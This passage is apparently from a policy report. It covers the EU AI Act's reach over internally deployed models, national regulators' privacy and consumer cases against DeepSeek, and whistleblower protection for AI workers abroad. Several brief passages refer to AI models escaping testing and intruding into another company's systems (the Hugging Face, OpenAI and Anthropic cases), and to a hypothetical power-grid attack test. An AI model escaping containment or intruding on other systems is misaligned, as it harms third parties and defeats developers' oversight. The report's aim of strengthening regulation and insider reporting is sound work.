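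### Models that a company uses but does not sell

After testing a model, a developer can use it inside its own organisation without ever offering it to outsiders. This is called internal deployment. Staff might use it to write software, review contracts or design the next model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

Pistillo notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that AI researchers commonly assume the models a developer uses internally are often its most capable. If a developer judged its strongest model too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own staff, the AI Office could have the least power to act on the most alarming insider reports.

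Pistillo treats the question as open but explains how the Act might nonetheless apply. The argument starts from the rule on putting AI systems into service, which covers foreign providers that supply a system for their own use in the EU. A developer in San Francisco that gives the engineers in its Dublin office an internal coding agent may therefore have put a system into service in the EU.

That covers the system, but the most important duties here apply to models, and for models Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo tries to close this gap with recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. This would cover many internal uses, because a model usually needs software, tools and permissions before it can do much for staff. The European Commission also says that an AI agent typically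 contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. So the coding agent in Dublin could bring its underlying model under the Act, and with it the duty to assess systemic risks.

However, under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. This exception would probably cover a model that summarises the minutes of staff meetings, but not one that writes much of the code for a product on sale in Europe.

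The hardest case is a model that helps to develop its successor. The developer could say that this is internal work and that the successor will have to comply when it goes on sale. The Commission could answer that the work is essential to providing the successor, particularly if the company no longer has enough human researchers to build it without the model. The Act does not define "essential". But as Pistillo notes, the Commission's guidelines list a company's use of a model for internal processes as an example of placing on the market, so the Commission evidently does not regard all internal use as exempt.

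The argument also does not cover a developer that lets only staff outside Europe use the agent, because that developer has not supplied the system for use in the Union. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if staff in Europe use research results that the system produced abroad. But the output rule covers systems, and it would not by itself place the underlying model on the market. A developer could probably avoid the AI Office by cutting off its European staff's access to the model, which would not make the model safer.

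Pistillo also considers a broader reading, under which a developer places a model on the market by making it available for use in its own business. This reading would cover the coding agent without relying on recital 97. But it would leave little difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats separately. Pistillo therefore doubts that this reading will prevail and relies more on the argument from recital 97.

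There is a practical argument for covering these models too. If the Act left them out, it would apply to internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to those built on the most capable ones. The drafters probably did not want that. They may not have thought much about companies keeping their best models for internal use.

### When internal work counts as research

Article 2(6) exempts a model or system if scientific research and development is the only reason someone built it and put it into service. A developer might argue that this covers everything it does with an internal model, but a model that it also plans to sell, or that its lawyers use to check contracts, has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until the developer markets the result or puts it into service.

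The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes work on scaling up manufacture. By analogy, Article 2(6) would exempt a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises, but not an internal model used to find cheaper ways to train the company's next product.

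The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Pistillo points out. Scientific research can be enormous, as it is at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and the EU's data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A company's purpose may also be hard to determine, since a discovery about how models learn can end up in a product a few months later. But the idea of controlled conditions is useful for the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Regulators can be more lenient with a laboratory experiment if an accident is likely to stay in the laboratory, and the accidents in these cases did not. The idea of controlled conditions therefore gives the Commission's comparison with a virus a somewhat firmer legal basis, though the idea comes from another law and bears on Article 2(6), not on the testing exemption in Article 2(8).

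Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting only what happens before any deployment, internal or external, so the exemption would end when employees start to use the model for their ordinary work. In practice, companies mix testing with use. Late in training, Anthropic gave its staff successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for both provisional use and evaluation, and a growing number of staff used them, so it would be difficult to say on which day testing ended.

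California's SB 53 deals with the question more directly. It expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, according to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises Pistillo's analysis. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that fewer than one in three of the provisions it examined on assessing systemic risk apply to a model before its release.

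### Reporting a danger in a model that is never released

Suppose the company in Hangzhou sells one model in Europe and keeps a stronger one for its own staff, and the engineer in London found the grid test in the stronger model's logs. The AI Office's reporting tool will accept her report whether or not the company has broken the Act, but what officials can do with it depends on how the company uses the stronger model.

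If the company is still only testing the stronger model, and nothing has escaped, the anonymous official's account suggests that the Commission would not enforce the Act. If engineers in a Munich office already use the model as a coding agent, the AI Office could follow Pistillo's argument and ask for the systemic risk assessment. If only staff in Hangzhou use it, to build the next version of the European product, officials would do better to request the company's assessment of the model on sale and ask whether tests on related models had affected it. The company might then have to disclose the grid test even if the Commission had not proved that the stronger model comes under the Act.

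The engineer should therefore also report who uses the model, in which countries and since when, and whether the company developed it from one that it sells in Europe. These facts would help officials, even if they may seem minor next to a simulated blackout, and outsiders can rarely find them out.

They may not hear of accidents either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but a less capable victim might not have noticed, and a dangerous test that stays inside the company has no victim to complain. Members of the scientific panel have raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article. Küsters points out that the public knows about the Hugging Face incident only because two companies were willing to disclose it.

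The dispute over testing could also affect the protection of an insider such as one of the engineer's colleagues in Munich, whose contract falls under EU law. The Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and the company could argue that there was no breach because the model was never on the market. The colleague would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within the directive's scope, even if that belief proved wrong. A colleague who reported that the model had escaped and entered a European company's systems could cite the Commission's view that the Act applies. That view would be harder to rely on if the report concerned a test that stayed inside the laboratory, however dangerous the result.

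## DeepSeek: what regulators could do to a developer with no local office

The European Commission has not yet completed a case under the AI Act, but other regulators have spent almost two years dealing with DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that had no office in their countries. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its chatbot topped the charts in Apple's American app store. Authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany acted against the company under privacy and consumer law. None of these cases is known to have begun with an insider's report, but they show what officials might achieve with one against a company whose offices they cannot enter.

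### Italy's order on personal data

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. The company answered the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, it wrote that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

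The GDPR covers companies outside the Union if they offer goods or services to people inside it. On 30 January Italian officials confirmed that the app had gone from the stores, but found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering its service in Italy. The same day, it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people there and warned of fines and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The breaches it listed included a privacy policy available only in English, data storage in China without the required safeguards, and the lack of a representative in the EU.

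The Garante needed only two days because it could establish most of this from DeepSeek's website and the company's reply, without seeing anything in Hangzhou. An insider could have added little to that order, but officials would have had almost no way to learn of a hidden test without one.

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of regulators' responses, found that the ban was still in force a year later. By then authorities in about a dozen other EU countries had asked questions, opened investigations or received complaints. DeepSeek had no base in the EU, so no single national authority took the lead.

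Greece's authority got a quick result with a specific order. On 21 May 2025 it ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU, and a week later the company reported that it had chosen Prighter, a firm in Vienna. That gave regulators and users an address to write to, though a GDPR representative does not replace the one the AI Act requires.

### The Italian case about false answers

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened its own case on 2 April 2025 under the Consumer Code's ban on unfair commercial practices. It suspected that DeepSeek was not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce.

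This time the company cooperated. It asked to see the case file, sent representatives to a hearing in September and answered the authority's questions. According to the AGCM's decision (2025), it also confirmed that people in Italy had been able to use its website since November 2023. That is hard to reconcile with its statement to the Garante in January that it had not entered the Italian market.

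DeepSeek argued that no developer had eliminated hallucinations and that it already labelled its answers "for reference only". But the label was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The company offered to put a permanent Italian warning below the chat box and on the registration page, to add another to answers on subjects such as medicine and law, and to translate its terms of use. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM made these commitments binding and closed the case without finding a breach. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out. Breaking them could cost it between €10,000 and €10 million, and repeated breaches could lead to a suspension of its business for up to 30 days. The warnings were in place by the end of April 2026, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026).

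DeepSeek also promised to change how it develops its models by filtering low-quality material out of its training data, training the models further on specialised questions and answers, and letting them consult current sources. The AGCM called this particularly significant. But hardly anyone outside the company can check how it filters its data the way anyone in Italy can check whether a warning appears on a screen. The decision sets no numerical target for reducing hallucinations, and it relies on a report from DeepSeek as proof that the company has carried out its promises.

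The AGCM can reopen the case if DeepSeek breaks its commitments or if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information. An engineer at DeepSeek who knew that the filtering had never happened could give the authority grounds to do so. The authority could then impose a fine without having to prove the original complaint about warnings.

She might first have to work out which Italian authority to write to. AGCom, the communications regulator, considered DeepSeek a kind of search engine under its own supervision, so it declined to give an opinion that the AGCM had requested. The AGCM disagreed, citing a test on 10 December in which its officials asked the chatbot how it was and received a friendly greeting instead of search results.

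That small experiment also suggests that the Garante's ban had achieved little in practice. More than ten months after the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, officials at the AGCM, another Italian authority, were able to chat with it. The AGCM then accepted commitments to improve a service that DeepSeek could hardly provide to anyone in Italy without breaching the Garante's order.

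### South Korea's suspension and findings

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had more success with DeepSeek. It wrote to the company on 31 January 2025, about two weeks after the chatbot launched there, and had to use email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. The commission soon discovered that the app was sending user data to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law.

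The Korean commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed the problems. The company agreed and stopped new downloads at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who already had the app could keep using it.

On 24 April the commission published its findings under the Personal Information Protection Act. It found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or mentioning it in its privacy policy. The data included what people typed into the chatbot, which DeepSeek sent to Volcano Engine, a ByteDance subsidiary. A Korean official confirmed this transfer in ABS-CBN's *S. Korea says DeepSeek transferred data to Chinese company without consent*. DeepSeek said it used Volcano for security and to improve the service.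 The commission considered sending the prompts unnecessary for those purposes.

By the time the findings came out, the company had fixed much of this. It had let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, added age checks, written a Korean privacy policy, repaired security flaws and, on 10 April, blocked further transfers of prompts to Volcano. The commission also told it to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), if DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the force of an official order and the company would have to report on its progress within 60 days.

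DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April, just over ten weeks after the suspension. The commission had let the company choose the date. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the commission's recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described the acceptance as partial. The commission planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

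Christakis and Raj offer three reasons DeepSeek was more cooperative in Korea than in Europe. The Korean regulator had imposed severe penalties before, Korean law made foreign companies more accountable through their local representatives, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than that of any single European country. They also note that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1, so it may have been unable to answer a dozen regulators at once.

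The Greek and Italian competition cases suggest another reason: DeepSeek tended to comply when an authority named steps that would settle the matter. The Garante had instead prohibited all processing of Italians' data while it continued to investigate. If this explanation is right, an official with an insider's report would do well to ask the company for a specific document or change. But Berlin also gave DeepSeek specific options, and the company took none of them.

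### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. Kamp considered DeepSeek subject to the GDPR because it offered the app in German and described it in German in the stores. Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires safeguards for data that leaves the EU, and Kamp found no convincing evidence that DeepSeek had them.

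When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner could have fined it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Officials said a fine would be difficult to enforce against a foreign company, Notebookcheck reported. On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The notices went to the two companies' European subsidiaries, which EU authorities can reach much more easily than an office in Hangzhou.

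Article 16 requires a platform to consider such a notice, but the platform decides what to do about it. By August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both stores still offered it in Germany in January 2026. In Italy and South Korea, DeepSeek itself had withdrawn the app from the stores, so none of these cases shows a regulator getting Apple or Google to remove it against the developer's wishes.

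The legal argument in Berlin's notice may have been weak. Christakis and Raj point out that, according to guidance from the EU's privacy authorities, data that users send directly to a foreign company is not a "transfer" under the part of the GDPR that contains Article 46. DeepSeek would still have other duties, including data security, on which the Garante had relied. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects more broadly that such notices make Apple and Google the judges of complicated privacy disputes. An app could also become illegal in one EU country but stay legal in another.

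App stores would be even less able to judge a report like the engineer's. Google's lawyers can check a privacy policy against the rules on data storage, but to convince them that a model is dangerous, officials might have to show them what the engineer had said about the grid test. Each additional reader would make her employer more likely to find out who she was. Removing an app also leaves in place the website and every product that other companies have built on the model.

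### Fines that a foreign company does not pay

The Berlin officials had reason to doubt that a fine would work. Several European authorities had already tried to punish Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines total almost €96 million.

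Clearview had no office in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb, which had filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, said that European authorities had still not found a way to enforce their fines and bans. The Dutch authority had also said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. A personal penalty might matter more to managers who want to travel to Europe, because they would be within the authorities' reach there, like the French officer of the *Lotus*.

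The UK's dispute with Clearview was about whether the law applied to the company. The Information Commissioner, the country's privacy regulator, fined Clearview just over £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's service was connected with monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover the company's work for foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal.

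The ruling helps British regulators act against foreign companies that monitor people in Britain, even if all their customers are abroad. It would help the engineer less, because a model can be dangerous without monitoring anyone. Even if Clearview loses the rest of its appeal, the regulator will still have to collect the fine from a company in the United States.

Clearview could ignore European fines more easily than DeepSeek could ignore the Korean suspension, because Clearview was not trying to win ordinary users in the countries that fined it. An unpaid fine may be only a minor inconvenience to a developer that has already left the market.

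### Training, internal tests and downloaded models

Users could see most of what regulators got DeepSeek to change: the stores that carried the app, the warnings on the screen and the privacy policy. From February 2025, the policy had a section for Europeans that set out their rights and the legal basis for each use of their data. Some changes applied only in certain countries. From March 2025, Korean users could keep their prompts out of training, but Christakis and Raj found no clear equivalent for Europeans in the policy of December 2025.

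Regulators had some influence on the company's technical work through the Korean changes and the promises to the AGCM. But none of the four cases made an internal safety test public, and the laws behind them gave officials little reason to ask for one. The engineer's grid test used a simulated city and probably no personal data, so a privacy authority might have to tell her that her report was outside its remit.

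Privacy regulators can sometimes order a model's deletion. In a case involving the payment company Kakao Pay, the Korean regulator did so on the grounds that data had been illegally transferred to China, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. An insider who knew that a developer had trained a dangerous model on unlawfully obtained data might be more likely to prompt action by reporting the data than by reporting the danger. But such an order would have limited effect if the developer had published the weights.

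DeepSeek had made R1 available to download, and no regulator could recall the copies. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to an American government evaluation that Christakis and Raj cite. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on a server in Lisbon need not send any data to China, which removes the main privacy objection. India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers for similar reasons, after security checks. But local hosting would not prevent a model from helping someone attack a power grid, if it were capable of that.

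Governments had more control over their own computers, where they could ban DeepSeek without its cooperation. Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic and several American agencies restricted or banned it on official systems. In August 2025 the University of Idaho, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, extended its ban on using DeepSeek on the department's devices to include downloadable models. An insider's warning could prompt a similar decision quickly, since a government can stop using a product without proving that its maker broke the law.

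The effect of these actions on DeepSeek's growth is less clear. Microsoft researchers estimated its market share in January 2026 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, with low use in North America and Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute much of the difference to regulation and security warnings. But Western users could also choose strong American chatbots, some of which are unavailable in China and Russia, so DeepSeek might have remained small in Europe even without regulatory action.

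The AI Office could ask DeepSeek about safety testing. As of early December 2026, it was not publicly known to have acted against DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer, though some of the unnamed recipients of the Commission's first requests may have been Chinese. R1 is still within the AI Act's grace period for older models.

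## Liu v. Siemens: whether the law protects a reporter who works abroad

As far as outsiders know, the regulators that dealt with DeepSeek had no insider to protect. If someone had lost a job in Hangzhou for helping them, a European or Korean court would have had to decide whether its country's whistleblower law applied to a job in China. American courts have considered several times whether US whistleblower law applies to jobs abroad, though not in cases about AI, and the employees lost all four of the leading appeals between 2006 and 2024. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, still pays large rewards to informants abroad.

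### A compliance officer in China

Liu Meng-Lin, a citizen and resident of Taiwan, was a compliance officer in the healthcare division of Siemens China, a subsidiary of Siemens AG, a German corporation whose shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Liu came to believe that Siemens employees were indirectly making improper payments to officials in China and North Korea to sell medical equipment. He reported this inside the company, including to a senior executive in Shanghai. By his account, Siemens responded by gradually restricting his authority, then demoting him and finally firing him. Two months later he told the SEC that Siemens had broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials.

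Liu also sued Siemens in New York under the Dodd-Frank Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against people who report breaches of securities law. The trial court dismissed the case, and on 14 August 2014 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, upheld the dismissal. At that early stage the judges had to assume that Liu's allegations were true, so they did not decide whether anyone had paid a bribe.

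Congress can regulate conduct abroad, but American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Judge Gerard Lynch began with this presumption in *Liu v. Siemens AG* (2014). To win, Liu therefore had to show either that his case was domestic or that Congress had meant the retaliation rule to apply in other countries.

The judges readily decided that the case was foreign. Liu lived in Taiwan and worked for a Chinese company. He had complained to superiors in China and Germany about payments in China, North Korea and Hong Kong, and his employers had apparently decided to fire him in China or Germany. The only American connection was Siemens's stock exchange listing in New York. Liu argued that by choosing to list there, Siemens had accepted American securities law, including its protection for whistleblowers. But in *Morrison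 v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court had ruled that people who bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia could not sue under an American fraud rule, even though the bank also had securities listed in New York. Lynch reasoned that if a listing did not bring those purchases under American law, it could not bring Liu's dismissal under it either.

Liu then argued that Dodd-Frank covered Siemens because it provides that "no employer" may retaliate. But the Supreme Court had already held that such general words do not show an intention to regulate abroad. Liu also pointed to another section of the act, which writes the effects doctrine into statute by letting the American government bring some fraud cases over foreign conduct with foreseeable and substantial effects in the United States. The court thought this section weakened Liu's case, because it showed that Congress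 knew how to extend a rule abroad and had not done so for retaliation.

Liu's best argument was that Dodd-Frank also lets the SEC reward informants, and the SEC plainly expected to pay foreigners. The agency had discussed their tax forms and barred employees of foreign governments from receiving awards. Judge Lynch answered that the reward provision could apply abroad even if the protection against retaliation did not. He reasoned that paying a person for information intrudes much less on another country's sovereignty than telling a foreign company how to treat its non-American staff there.

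That is a reasonable distinction. If a German court ordered a Californian start-up to rehire an engineer in Palo Alto under German law, many Californians would object. But the argument is strongest when the employee's own country protects whistleblowers well. When it doesn't, a court that declines to apply its law abroad leaves the employee with no remedy anywhere, and colleagues who see what happened have good reason to keep quiet.

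Congress could change the rule, as it did for federal employment discrimination law. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that that law did not apply abroad, and the same year Congress extended it to American citizens working in other countries for American-controlled companies. A similar amendment for whistleblowers would not have helped Liu, who was not an American citizen and did not work for an American company.

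The Second Circuit left open whether Dodd-Frank protects an employee who has complained only to the employer. The Supreme Court decided in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it does not. Siemens fired Liu before he wrote to the SEC, so he would now lose on that ground as well. Inside the United States too, an employee who follows company policy and tells a manager first has no Dodd-Frank protection until the SEC has the report. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects complaints to a supervisor, but only about fraud and breaches of securities law.

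### A remote employee with American managers

Few AI workers are as far removed from the United States as Liu was. An engineer in Montreal or London may have a manager in San Francisco and work all day on American servers. That engineer's position is closer to that of Tayo Daramola, a Canadian who worked remotely from Montreal for Oracle Canada. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, decided his case on 6 February 2024.

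FindLaw's *Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc* records that Oracle put Daramola in charge of introducing an online shop for college bookstores in Texas, Utah and Washington. Daramola concluded that Oracle was defrauding these customers because it could not deliver the promised features at the agreed price, and reported this to Oracle's American company and to the SEC. Oracle then removed Daramola from the project. A supervisor offered another role, withdrew the offer when Daramola again refused to take part in what looked like fraud, and lowered Daramola's performance rating. Daramola resigned and sued in California under Dodd-Frank, Sarbanes-Oxley and California law.

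The Ninth Circuit agreed with *Liu* that Congress had not extended the retaliation rules abroad. It then asked whether the case was still domestic. Under the Supreme Court's test, judges identify a rule's "focus", meaning the conduct it regulates or the people and interests it protects, and ask whether the relevant conduct took place in the United States. If it did, the rule applies even if much else happened abroad. The court decided that the focus of Sarbanes-Oxley's retaliation rule is protecting employees from retaliation at work, so it looked at where the employment relationship was centred.

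Daramola had American supervisors, colleagues and customers, and submitted working hours to the American company. But Daramola was a Canadian living in Canada, with a Canadian employer and a contract under Canadian law. The court found that the ties to Canada outweighed those to the United States. It also rejected the argument that Daramola had worked in California by using Oracle's servers there. So much of the world's computing passes through American servers that the presumption would rarely have applied if the court had accepted this argument.

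Courts reached the same result in two other appeals. In *Carnero v. Boston Scientific* (2006), the employee worked for subsidiaries in Argentina and Brazil but often travelled to Massachusetts, where managers closely controlled his work. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), an American citizen at Morgan Stanley in Hong Kong reported possible breaches of American securities law to superiors in New York. He alleged that people in the United States had orchestrated the retaliation against him. Neither American citizenship nor retaliation directed from the United States was enough to bring an employee working abroad under the law's protection.

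The Ninth Circuit did leave room for other cases, accepting that an employee abroad might be so closely "intertwined" with an American parent company that American law could apply. An AI researcher whom a San Francisco company sends to London for six months, on an American contract and payroll, would have a much better argument for protection than a permanent employee of its British subsidiary, even if both worked in the same office and read the same test logs.

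The court also did not decide whether the Dodd-Frank rule has a different focus, because Daramola had not argued that it did. A future employee could argue that the rule focuses on getting information to the SEC, which happens in the United States wherever the informant lives. This argument has some force, since Dodd-Frank protects only people who have gone to the SEC. But the SEC undermined it in 2014 when explaining why it could pay an informant abroad.

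### Rewards for people the law does not protect

On 22 September 2014, less than six weeks after the judgment in *Liu*, the SEC announced an award of more than $30 million to someone living outside the United States. The award was more than double the programme's previous record of $14 million, and the fourth to an informant abroad. According to the agency's head of enforcement, the information exposed a continuing fraud that would have been very hard to detect. The SEC (2014) invited tips from "anyone, anywhere" in the same announcement.

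An informant can receive between 10% and 30% of what the government collects if the information leads to a successful SEC case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2014) explains why the agency could pay the award at issue despite *Liu*. In the agency's view, an award has a sufficient connection to the United States whenever the SEC brings the resulting case there under American securities law, even if the informant is foreign, sent the tip from abroad, or reported misconduct that took place entirely abroad. The SEC wrote that the retaliation rules are different because they generally focus on the employment relationship. The Ninth Circuit later held something close to this about Sarbanes-Oxley, and an employer would quote the SEC's statement against anyone who argued that the rules focus on something else.

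A country can therefore act on a report from abroad and pay for it without protecting the person who sent it from their employer. The SEC keeps informants' identities confidential, which may prevent retaliation. But if a company identifies the informant, the most the SEC can offer someone abroad is a share of a penalty that may arrive years later or not at all. In one case in fiscal 2025, an informant had saved investigators a great deal of time but received nothing when the award was decided, because the agency had not yet collected any money.

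The SEC also reduces awards to people who wait too long. The recipient in 2014 delayed because they were unsure whether the agency would act, and the SEC called the delay unreasonable because investors kept losing money in the meantime. But for an employee without legal protection, waiting until a new job is secure may be sensible.

The SEC took some account of this in December 2017, when it awarded more than $4.1 million to a former company insider, a foreign national working outside the United States (SEC, 2017). It reduced the award because of the informant's delay, but by less than it might have. *SEC Issues $4.1 Million Award to Overseas Whistleblower* (Chinn and Mufson, 2017) gives as one reason that the informant probably could not have brought a retaliation claim after *Liu*. The order was more cautious and called the legal position "unclear", as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie.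 *Daramola* has since made the position clearer and less favorable to people abroad.

People abroad send tips to the SEC despite weak protection. More than 550 did so in the 2017 fiscal year, about 12% of everyone who took part in its whistleblower programme, Perkins Coie reports. Of the first 106 people to receive awards, 19 were foreign nationals or lived abroad, according to JD Supra. By March 2021 the SEC had heard from people in 130 countries. That month it announced an award of more than $5 million to joint informants abroad. The SEC (2021) said that it might have struggled to detect the misconduct without them.

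The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) has the most recent figures on where tips come from, but it gives no total for tips from abroad, so we can't tell whether the 12% share has grown. It counts about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two individuals. Most of the tips came from inside the United States, and Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China sent the most from abroad. Outten & Golden, another law firm, notes that China was not among the top five a year earlier. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that awards rose from just over $60 million for 48 people in fiscal 2025 to more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, when the SEC made 65 individual awards.

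These figures show that people abroad will report without protection if an agency offers money and confidentiality, but they don't count those who stayed silent. The programme also doesn't pay for a warning just because it concerns a dangerous model. The engineer in London could claim an award only if hiding the grid test also broke American securities law, for instance because her employer had sold shares to American investors while misleading them about its safety testing.

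### Whether EU law protects staff in San Francisco or Beijing

The AI Office accepts reports from anywhere, so the same gap could arise in Europe. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. But a directive requires member states to pass laws and does not itself bind private employers, so an employee who loses a job for reporting needs a member state's whistleblower law and a court that will apply it.

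Article 4 of the directive covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, managers, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff and job applicants. According to the preamble, they need not be EU citizens, so a Chinese engineer in Munich has the same protection as a German colleague. People who report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualify on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. If a reporter shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason.

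But the directive does not say whether it covers work outside the Union. An employee in California could argue that it should cover her work, because EU law on AI models depends on people with inside knowledge, and many of those people work in California or China. The EU's Court of Justice has occasionally applied employment rights outside the Union. In *Boukhalfa* (1996), it held that a Belgian employee of the German embassy in Algiers could rely on the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality. However, her employer was a member state, and German law governed part of her employment. An American company's employee in San Francisco has neither of these connections to the EU.

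Suppose an American developer fires a safety tester in San Francisco for writing to the AI Office about a model on sale in Europe. The tester first needs a European court with jurisdiction. Under the Brussels I recast, the EU's regulation on jurisdiction in civil cases, employees can sue an employer in the EU country where it has its seat or where they habitually work. They can also sue a foreign employer where it has a European branch, if the dispute arises from that branch's activities. None of these rules helps the tester, who works in California for a Californian company whose Dublin sales office had nothing to do with the dismissal. National rules may still help a few people. France, for example, generally lets its citizens sue foreign defendants in French courts.

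Even then, the French judges would probably apply Californian law. The Rome I Regulation, which determines the law governing a contract, starts with the law the parties chose, but that choice can't deprive employees of the mandatory protections of the country where they habitually work. If the parties made no choice, the law of that country normally applies, unless the contract is clearly more closely connected with another. Under each of these tests, Californian law almost certainly governs the tester's contract, just as Chinese law would govern the contract of someone who works in Beijing.

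The result could change if the tester worked for the developer's Irish subsidiary under a contract that specified Irish law. The tester could then sue in Dublin, and the main question would be whether Ireland's whistleblower statute covers work done in California. For staff abroad, which company employs them and which law their contract specifies may matter as much under EU rules as they did for Daramola.

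A lawyer might also invoke Article 9 of Rome I, which lets courts apply their own country's rules, whatever law governs the contract, if the country regards those rules as crucial to its public interests. The Court of Justice had reached a similar result in *Ingmar* (2000), where a Californian company had chosen Californian law for its contract with a sales agent in the United Kingdom, then a member state. The court held that the agent could still claim compensation under EU rules. That reasoning would help an engineer in Munich whose contract specifies Chinese law, but it does little for someone in Beijing because it depended on the agent working in the Union.

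Some European protections apply wherever the informant works. Officials in Brussels can keep an informant's name confidential whether that person works in Beijing or Munich. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also treats not retaliating against people who inform authorities about systemic risks as a sign of a healthy company culture, and does not limit this to staff in Europe. If a company that has signed the code fires the tester, the AI Office could ask it to explain, which might deter some companies from retaliating.

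### California's SB 53

The tester would do better to start with SB 53, in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

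A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a colleague in sales who saw the same alarming result by accident does not. A freelancer does not qualify either, because the law protects only employees. Staff outside the definition may be able to use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report illegal conduct.

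SB 53 does not limit the term "frontier developer" to American companies. If the Hangzhou company opened a laboratory in San Francisco and had trained a large enough model, a safety tester there could probably rely on SB 53 against the company, but its staff in London or Hangzhou probably could not. California's courts apply their own presumption that state laws do not apply outside the state, and the Ninth Circuit used it to reject Daramola's claims under Californian law. The court cited an earlier Californian decision that labour laws do not cover a non-resident's work outside the state, even when that work concerns people in California. *Daramola* predates SB 53, but nothing in SB 53 clearly extends it to employees abroad.

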